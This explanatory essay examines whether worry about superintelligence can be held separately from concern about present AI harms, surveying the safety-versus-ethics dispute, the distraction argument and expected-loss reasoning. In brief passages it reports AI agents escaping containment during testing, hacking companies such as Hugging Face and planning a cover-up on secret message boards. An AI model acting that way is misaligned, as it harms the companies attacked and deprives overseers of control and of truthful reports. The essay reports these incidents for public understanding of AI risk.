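# Worrying about superintelligence without asking everyone to: how concern about AI risks can be divided

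## What the claim says and how the dispute arose

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) think that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual task, could one day kill everyone or take lasting control of the world. Others work on harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and surveillance, and some of them object that talk of extinction draws attention away from it. One way to settle the dispute is to let both groups continue their work. On this view, it is reasonable for some people to worry about superintelligence as a distinct problem and for others not to.

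The essayist Scott Alexander put the claim into words in 2021, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to a newspaper article by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Alexander did not ask everybody to be concerned. He thought that superintelligence differs enough from the other reasons to worry about AI to make it "fair for some people to worry about it separately." That statement combines three assertions:

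- Some people may worry about superintelligence.
- They may treat it as a problem in its own right, and not as an extension of the harms that AI does now.
- Everyone else does nothing wrong by not sharing the worry.

To justify some people worrying about superintelligence, the danger only has to be plausible enough that a sensible person could spend time on it. Treating it as separate from other AI risks takes a further argument, which Alexander makes by comparing AI with electricity. Electricity helps a police state power its cameras and fences, and it put lamplighters out of work, but in both cases people are using a tool. A superintelligent system would be a new kind of actor, with an ethics that people only partly control. Critics dispute this picture. DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, holds that the builders of a system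 are accountable for it, not the system itself. On that view, an AI that escaped control would be another harm that a company had done to the public.

The claim that people who are not worried about superintelligence do nothing wrong applies only to their own lack of worry, not to telling others to stop worrying. Alexander wrote the essay to scold Acemoglu, who was not worried, but he objected specifically to Acemoglu telling other people to stop worrying without, as Alexander saw it, giving any argument against the danger.

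Accepting all of this leaves open how large the risk is and what governments should fund or forbid. Alexander wrote only that a superintelligence able to destroy the world might be a really big problem. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in three can both accept the claim, although the second person may find it harder to grant that the rest of the world does nothing wrong by focusing on other things.

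### Four things that "worry" can mean

Worrying about superintelligence can mean believing that the risk is real, attending to it, working on it, or demanding policy about it, and a person can do some of these without the others. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic for people who wanted to talk about slowing AI down, held in a park between the offices of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Matthew Khoriaty had turned down a software job at Amazon with a salary of nearly $200,000 to take a fellowship with an AI safety nonprofit for a third of the pay. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI, wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents collaborate, supported international cooperation to slow the AI race, but thought recent hacking incidents were enough to justify it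 without talk of the end of the world.

The claim is easiest to defend when it is about attention and work. Nobody can attend to everything, and a society that faces many dangers needs specialists. The burden of Khoriaty's choice also fell mostly on Khoriaty, at least if work on one danger does not take needed resources from work on another.

The claim is harder to defend for beliefs than for career choices, because evidence bears on whether a risk is real in a way it doesn't bear on how to spend a career. If one person puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and another puts it near zero, at least one of those estimates is far off. But people can be wrong without being unreasonable, so the claim may hold for beliefs too.

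The claim that concern can be divided is hardest to maintain for policy demands. The complete ban on building superintelligence that Callender wants could not apply only to people who agree with him. It would also bind people who think the danger is imaginary, but without a ban, people who think the danger is real would remain exposed to it.

### Superintelligence, existential risk and present harms

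The idea of superintelligence is much older than the dispute. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, traces the concern to a 1966 paper in which Irving Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine." Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in the breadth of ability they require. Baum asks for a computer smarter than humans across a wide range of cognitive domains. A group of AI researchers, writing in The Conversation in June 2023, required it to be smarter than humans at every task and called the concept even more speculative than human-level AI. The breadth matters because current systems are uneven, and one can do historic mathematics and still fall short of superintelligence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician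 at Anthropic, announced that work with the company's model Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, responded in a post that "superintelligence is arriving," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yet three months earlier Acemoglu, who also admired the new proofs, had said that using the models takes "a lot of detailed babysitting," according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*.

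An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This includes a world in which people survive but never again decide anything important. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reduces the basic case for such a risk from AI to two premises. The first is that people can build, fairly soon, a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world. The second is that the machine may form goals very different from human values, and put them ahead of human welfare, unless its developers make sure its goals match those values. Researchers call this matching "alignment."

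Present harms are those that AI systems already cause. DAIR's list from 2023 includes the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and art without consent, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Häggström adds threats to privacy and the energy that AI systems consume. Such lists vary, and whether they include lost jobs depends on whether the writer thinks the losses have begun.

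### Two research communities

In a November 2022 talk that Häggström recounts, the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other."

AI safety research developed around concerns about loss of control, misuse and catastrophic failure. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) begin its history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this concern into an engineering agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, has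 heavily influenced the field.

AI ethics research developed around fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed AI, and it draws on critical theory and social studies of science and technology. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gained momentum when systems in everyday use began to produce visible, documented harms. The different origins of AI safety and AI ethics show in how their researchers explain failures. When a system misbehaves, a safety researcher tends to look for a mistake in the objective its designers specified, while an ethics researcher tends to ask whose interests the objective served and which old inequalities the system has absorbed.

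The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. But more than half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the groups are divided more by whom they work with than by what they study.

"Despise" is probably too strong, at least for what researchers publish. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model rate how far each of 3,555 papers, less a few with no available text, engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as radical confrontation, their term for attempts to discredit the other side. Much of the disengagement must be innocent, since a paper on the inner workings of a neural network has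 no reason to bring up discrimination. The two sides have mostly fought in open letters, in newspapers and on social media.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers on the dispute often call present harms "near-term" issues and existential risk a "long-term" one. The names were defensible in 2016, when Baum could write that superintelligent machines might be decades or centuries away. Häggström notes that as late as 2020, the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI had a median three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had dropped to under ten years, and Häggström proposed abandoning the terms. The case for abandoning them has since grown stronger. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next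 decade above 10%.

"Near-term" fits present harms no better. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. They add that the labels make people who work on "near-term" issues sound short-sighted and people who work on "long-term" ones sound wise. They also have doubts about "ethics" and "safety". Protecting future generations is an ethical aim, and a biased system used by police is a safety problem for the people it singles out.

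The labels also misplace the disagreement. Skeptics doubt that a catastrophe is coming, but few would say that one in eight years matters less than an unfair decision today. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes a typical view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), writing that "we have no idea how to create" superintelligent machines and that they may not be possible at all. Bristow and colleagues likewise count the perceived likelihood of out-of-control AI, along with values, among the root differences between the camps. A division between well-evidenced and speculative risks is therefore more accurate. Some people want solid evidence of a harm before they give it priority, while others will act on a good argument if enough is at stake.

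However, the evidence does not separate the two concerns cleanly. In *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu conceded that there was no conclusive evidence that the costs he described were imminent or substantial, so part of the case for worrying about ordinary AI was also a forecast. There is now some evidence to support the fear of losing control. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports that frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, had violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broken out of containment to hack real companies. These incidents do not show that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as speculation.

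### From 2016 to late 2026

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called the fear of superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" in *The New York Times*. Baum answered in October 2016 with a call for reconciliation. He wanted AI researchers to put the benefit of society ahead of technology for its own sake, and he wanted more technical work on AI safety and better government policy. He thought each of these would help with both present-day problems and superintelligence. He compared a drone that kills civilians while hunting terrorists to a superintelligence designed for the stock market that ends up attacking people. In both cases a machine does damage while pursuing another goal, and nobody yet knew how to prevent that reliably.

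In a 2021 article in *The Washington Post*, Acemoglu described what existing AI was doing to employment, democracy and people under surveillance, and advised readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence." Alexander later published a reply.

The dispute reached a wide public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential threats, released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures. DAIR replied three days after the release, welcoming some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but charging that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. That was not quite fair, since the signatories had asked about propaganda and job losses as well as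 nonhuman minds. But they had not mentioned exploited workers or stolen data, and the headlines focused on nonhuman minds.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, along with, by Goudarzi's (2023) count, more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people already feel must also be addressed.

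Objections began before the statement, when Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned on 15 May against science fiction "dressed up as science." In June the journal *Nature* told readers in an editorial to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price and Connelly (2023) wrote a rebuttal, *Nature and the Machines*, within weeks. A year later, Häggström found that calls for the other side to withdraw from public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. But he places himself mostly on the safety side, and Bristow and colleagues record slights against ethicists, including the dismissal of their concerns as "pet issues."

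The dispute intensified again on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within a week, Ball (2026) had restated the old objection in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. By then, though, McQue (2026) could describe a range of competing factions in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, where there had once seemed to be two. Acemoglu had already changed his view somewhat. In 2021 he had written that AI was capable of nothing close to true reasoning. By August 2026 he thought that anyone who still considered it a "stochastic parrot," a machine that only strings together plausible words, was in denial, but he was as worried about jobs as ever.

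## The view that worry about superintelligence crowds out present harms

Critics who call superintelligence a distraction argue that talk of extinction causes people to pay less attention to the harm AI already does, spend less on reducing it, or pass fewer laws about it. Most people who make this distraction argument also think a machine takeover is very unlikely, but someone could think the danger is real and still hold that public warnings do more harm than good.

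If the distraction argument is right, it is a problem for the idea that concern can be divided. Private worry doesn't affect other people, but if one group's warnings about superintelligence make it harder for another group to get a hearing about wrongful arrests, the first group has made things worse for people who never shared its worry.

### Whose harms lose out

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, begin *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023) with harms that AI tools on the market already cause. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, routine discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers.

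Present harms from AI fall mostly on people with little power. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, bases her moral argument on this fact. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people among those already at risk. She says that waiting for a threat to everyone implies that their troubles "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world." The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in facial analysis, calls people whom AI systems harm in this way "excoded."

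Whittaker's point works better as a complaint about who gets heard, namely that influential people started calling AI an emergency only when they could imagine themselves among the victims. It does not show that extinction matters less than present harms, because extinction would kill low-wage workers too.

Other critics focus on urgency. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement on the day it came out, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They thought a "rogue human" using AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also asked why anyone would trust society to handle the risks of future systems if it would not do the hard work on current ones.

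### Limited attention, money and legislative time

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, gives the most detailed account of how the distraction might work. Three of the four authors work at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the other is a vice president at Google. The essay considers an obvious reply to the distraction argument, which is that people who want to prioritize preventing extinction usually want to prioritize present harms too, so the two sides could agree on both.

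They answer that attention is limited and people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so public discussion gathers around a few subjects. If people copy one another in this way, a few thousand people worrying about superintelligence can make it the main topic, especially when the fear is as great as the end of humanity. Their worry would not draw other people's attention if everyone decided independently what to think about.

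Governments can also pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Buolamwini makes a similar complaint about resources and legislative attention in *Unmasking AI* (2023). Richards and colleagues compare AI with asteroids. A large asteroid could end human civilization, and one has struck before, but governments spend little on preventing another strike. Such a strike is improbable, and a bigger effort would take resources from problems like climate change. Richards and colleagues expect that making extinction by AI a global priority would likewise draw attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises.

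Even when a legislature finds time for both concerns, the remedies may conflict. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control. But according to Richards and colleagues, the same limits could make AI systems less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent. On a smaller scale, they say, researchers who must fill in questionnaires about how their work affects existential risk may spend less time asking whether it is reproducible or reinforces social biases.

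Richards and colleagues also claim that giving priority to existential risk may weaken efforts against known harms, while "the converse is not true." Limited resources alone cannot support this asymmetry, because a privacy bill takes up a legislature's time just as a superintelligence bill does. The asymmetry depends on their further claim that fixing today's flawed systems also makes extinction less likely, while rules written for imagined future systems do little for people now. The first half of that claim is plausible for problems such as AI systems that manipulate people, but it is harder to see how better privacy law would restrain a superintelligence.

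### What companies gain from talking about the future

Critics can hold this view without accusing anyone of bad faith. Richards and colleagues think most of the researchers who warn about superintelligence are sincere but have not considered the side effects. Other critics think the warnings serve the interests of the companies that build AI.

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when AI insiders warn of extinction, they are also telling investors that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented funding. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina*, an Argentine report from September 2026, Timnit Gebru makes a related charge that OpenAI uses advances in mathematics to impress the public and promote a story about a superintelligence that does not exist yet. The mathematics is real, so her objection must be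 to the conclusions that OpenAI invites people to draw from it.

The companies could also benefit from regulation if they get to shape it. Lazar and colleagues objected that industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement had proposed rules that would cement their own power. The investor Steve Eisman made a similar argument on television in September 2026, saying that the companies had nothing to keep competitors out and were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

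The charge that bears most directly on present harms is that talk of superintelligence shifts blame away from the people who make AI. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink," the writer Dan Davies's term for something onto which people can pass responsibility until it disappears. On this view, public discussion of what the technology might decide to do displaces discussion of what its makers are choosing to do now. In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, Gebru compares this to a bridge collapse, after which people ask who built the bridge so badly rather than why it decided to fall.

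These charges are hard to test, and some evidence goes against them. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that warnings from AI researchers had politicians calling for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth to justify their valuations before going public. It concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure." It adds that speaking out can help a whistleblower's career, though this doesn't make the warning false.

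The companies don't agree on a message either. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention, and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. Asianet Newsable reported that in September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build AI safely, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one." A company that wants to avoid regulation can dismiss talk of extinction as easily as promote it, so we can't infer which side of the debate serves a company just from knowing that it has an interest.

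### Who counts as an expert

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the two main complaints in the June 2023 *Nature* editorial. The first was that doomsday stories push countries into a race for AI, which brings companies investment, weakens calls to regulate them, and makes disastrous conflict more likely by speeding up new military technology. The second was that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules, leaving other people out. Price and Connelly quote the editorial's closing verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

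Several critics have developed the complaint about expertise. Shortly after the British government's 2023 AI summit, Myers West and Kak wrote in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* that discussions of AI were often far removed from how people use it. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* announced a paper by ethicists who accused industry leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolizing the debate and blamed reporters for inviting them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology leaders who present themselves as the only people able to protect humanity from what they are building.

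Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* gives an example from September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable," and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." The magazine complains that interviewers seldom ask how anyone arrived at such a number, because they assume the people who make the technology know best. Bender says in the article that journalists treat industry insiders as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box."

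The choice of experts affects which remedies people think of. An engineer who fears losing control of a system will probably suggest more research on control. A lawyer whose client was wrongly arrested after a false face match will probably suggest that the police stop using the software. Still, the critics have some platform. Swoboda and colleagues found that criticism of extinction talk sometimes gets extensive coverage in the media and very little in academic journals.

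### What the critics say now

The main critics still make this argument. At a digital rights conference in June 2023, Gebru called the extinction story a diversion, and was still saying so in September 2026. Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* describes a CNN interview from around the start of December in which Gebru included geopolitical rivalry among the subjects that draw attention away from discrimination and concentrated corporate power.

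The complaint about regulation has changed. In 2023 *Nature* warned that doomsday talk would weaken calls for regulation. By September 2026, according to MDZ, Gebru was objecting that politicians relied on press releases instead of consulting mathematicians, that Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing bills ever sooner after technical announcements, and that the haste produced badly written laws. The two complaints are compatible only if fear produces the wrong laws rather than preventing laws altogether. The policy scholar Jack Stilgoe appears to hold this view, warning in Prospect that rules written for "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies.

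Critics also disagree about what extinction warnings distract from. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research team Google Brain, said in September 2026 that they could distract from practical safety engineering, such as better testing and safeguards. Whittaker, by contrast, is concerned for marginalized people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a different objection. He writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the constant focus on the end of the world has made a bad situation worse. But he also defended Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, against personal attacks and thought some of what Coxon said was true.

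Events have made it harder to treat present harms and the risks of superintelligence as separate. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and planned a cover-up on secret message boards. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts this, tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. This is notable because The Nation is a left-wing magazine, and many statements of the distraction argument come from the left. Escaped agents that break into real companies are a present harm as well as a possible sign of something worse. Gebru's bridge comparison still applies, because someone built and tested those agents badly, but people can ask who was responsible and also worry that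 a much more powerful system may fail.

The Contrarian accused the industry of stirring up hype for its own benefit, but called the new attention good news in one respect. It said more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation, states and cities had become more active, and there was a bipartisan safety bill, although it had stalled. If so, the alarm drew some official attention to AI in general, even if critics wanted that attention to go elsewhere.

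In their argument from urgency, Lazar and colleagues assumed that most signatories of the 2023 statement thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could predict. If industry leaders believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they wrote, they should shut down their data centers at once. In September 2026 Coxon warned that the danger was only a few years away, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for greater safeguards and a slower pace, according to Asianet Newsable. A slower pace is much less than a shutdown, so the challenge to the companies' sincerity still has some force. But critics can no longer assume that the people giving the warnings think the danger is far away.

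### Testing the argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues set out the premises of the distraction argument, which had mostly appeared in newspapers and blogs. At least one of the seven authors has a stake in the outcome, since Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The others list only universities and similar institutions as affiliations.

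In their version, the argument starts by claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Political leaders aim their bills at possible future AI.

A second premise is that if existential-risk talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether existential-risk talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

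Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have produced both the investment and the fear. They add that more money might pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Their argument is reasonable, though the lack of evidence also means that nobody has ruled out a smaller contribution from extinction talk.

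Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside executives. They attribute the executives' prominence to wealth and power, because business leaders have long dominated policy debates in other industries too. Tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues accept that companies lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they blame this on ordinary commercial behavior.

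Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion toward the future. Their main counterexamples are Google's chief executive calling biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Two examples are weak evidence, since a company that apologizes after a public embarrassment may still prefer to talk about the distant future the rest of the time. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could cause some distraction if they talked only about systems that do not exist and explicitly played down current harms.

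For political leaders, they cite Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. This is their strongest evidence because it concerns what officials did rather than what companies intended, but it predates the alarm of 2026. Newsom also justified the veto partly by saying that the bill's focus on large models overlooked risks from smaller, specialized ones, which is close to the distraction argument.

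Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise. They argue that attention and resources do not always come out of a fixed total, and that there is suggestive evidence that a focus on existential risk can also raise attention to other risks. But they accept that this focus could cause "some" distraction, in principle and in practice, and that some trade-offs between kinds of risk may be real. For example, someone concerned about present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone concerned about extinction might consider that ineffective. Overall, they conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported."

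### Which versions survive

The evidence goes against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which holds that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms. Survey experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such drop in concern, adding to the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues collected. Whether worry about superintelligence diverts money and legislative time from present harms is still an open question, because a grant budget or a legislature's calendar has a fixed size, unlike public concern. Answering that question requires records of what governments and funders did.

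The argument that the remedies conflict is stronger. Limits on open models would affect transparency even if every citizen cared equally about both kinds of harm. The complaint about expertise also partly holds, because Swoboda and colleagues tested a narrower claim. They showed that executives are not the only voices in the debate, but not that people harmed by AI get a fair hearing. Richards and colleagues make the related point that leading AI ethics researchers signed neither the 2023 statement nor the pause letter.

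A company might promote fear of superintelligence to attract investors without distracting anyone from present harms, so charges about corporate motives can be true even if public concern about those harms has not fallen. But the charges are not evidence for or against the danger being real. A firm that sells flood barriers profits from fear of floods whether or not a flood is likely. The charges are a good reason to look for evidence from people with no money at stake.

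Every version of this view depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, because attention to one problem is a distraction only if another problem deserves it more. Richards and colleagues recognize this, and compare the case for putting extinction first with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because any chance of eternal damnation is too terrible to risk. They object that an infinite loss makes even the tiniest probability seem decisive. But the case for concern does not need an infinite loss. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to eight thousand. People who accept the larger figure will find it odd to call the subject a distraction, while those who accept the smaller one may reasonably want most of the attention to go elsewhere.

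Richards and colleagues oppose making existential risk a global priority on the level of climate change or nuclear war, but they do not want research on it to stop. Lazar and colleagues accept discussion of extreme risks as long as it does not dominate the conversation. Both positions are compatible with Alexander's claim that some people may worry about superintelligence separately, unless those people ask everyone else to join them.

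## The view that everyone should put superintelligence first

Some people who fear superintelligence think the danger is so large that everyone should put it ahead of other worries about AI, or ahead of everything else. If they are right, someone who ignores superintelligence to work on biased software is making a serious mistake, and concern cannot be divided the way Alexander proposed.

People who want AI risk made a priority differ on how high it should rank. The Center for AI Safety's statement put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which leaves room for other priorities. Lazar and colleagues thought even this was a lot to ask, because global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems that humanity faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went much further in a 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI developments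 isn't enough*. He wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. But he was addressing governments, and a demand on governments is easier to defend than a demand on each person.

### Counting only the people alive today

The simplest argument for putting superintelligence first is based on expected deaths, which are the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, roughly the population of Germany. That figure is an average across many worlds facing the same 1% risk, in each of which AI would kill either everyone or no one.

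No present harm from AI comes near that total, so anyone who accepts the 1% and ranks problems by expected deaths will put superintelligence first among AI risks. But people can reasonably rank problems in other ways. For example, someone may think that the victim of a wrongful arrest has a claim against the police that is just as strong even if a larger danger exists elsewhere.

People often associate concern about extinction with longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the very long-run future. The calculation above doesn't depend on that view, because it leaves out everyone not yet born. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but now advises against using it in public debate. He thinks it is needlessly roundabout to appeal to people who may live thousands of years from now when the claim is that AI could kill all of us within years. Doing so may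 even make the problem sound less urgent.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, go further and argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument. If the loss of all future generations would outweigh everything else, a government should pay almost any price to reduce the risk slightly, even if that meant deep cuts to pensions and medical care. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley instead use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety.

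Shulman and Thornley start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, out of a world population of under nine billion, so an average American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

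Next they consider a package of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range the Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total by 7% a year because the benefit comes later than the cost. This puts the benefit at $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

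The weakest number in this calculation is the tenth of a percentage point, which is a modest assumption but still a guess. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and they find it plausible that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of every thousand.

Shulman and Thornley's budget also does not put AI first. Ord's figures make AI the largest of the three dangers, but the budget sets aside at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance out of about $320 billion in itemized costs, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. Someone choosing between problems needs to know how much good the next dollar or the next person could do, and the expected loss measures only how big a problem is.

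### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

This arithmetic requires a probability, and skeptics object that nobody knows it. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote the 2023 rebuttal to *Nature*, argues that people can judge whether to take a danger seriously without knowing its exact probability. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) defends a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He chose the title to be a slogan as easy to remember as "correlation is not causation."

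His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted such a disaster six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to go ahead. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers.

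NASA's management said it had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the real figure at about one in 100. Price argues that the standard for AI should be far stricter, because *Challenger* carried seven people and an existential catastrophe would kill eight billion. He suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. By that standard, a 1% chance of extinction would be 100,000 times too high.

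Price admits the comparison is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers knew the seals better than anyone, whereas AI researchers disagree about extinction. The machines that worry them also have no known launch date.

Price thinks the rule places the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger. In a criminal trial the burden falls mainly on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms do the opposite, treating many false alarms as possible heart attacks so as not to miss a real one. With AI, ignoring a real danger would be much worse than acting on a false alarm, so a case for ignoring it has to be extremely strong, while a case for taking it seriously does not. Price is therefore skeptical even of experts who dismiss the risk, unless they have honestly estimated the chance that they are wrong. He objects that the editors of *Nature* could not have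 known enough to rule out AI killing everyone, though he does not say that it will.

This argument is convincing for research and monitoring, which are inexpensive compared with the harm they might prevent, but less so for drastic measures. Emergency rooms can tolerate false alarms because an unnecessary heart test does little damage, but an unnecessary halt to AI could delay medical treatments and other benefits for years. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues more modestly for urgent investigation and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive. It accepts that people may disagree about which precautions to take.

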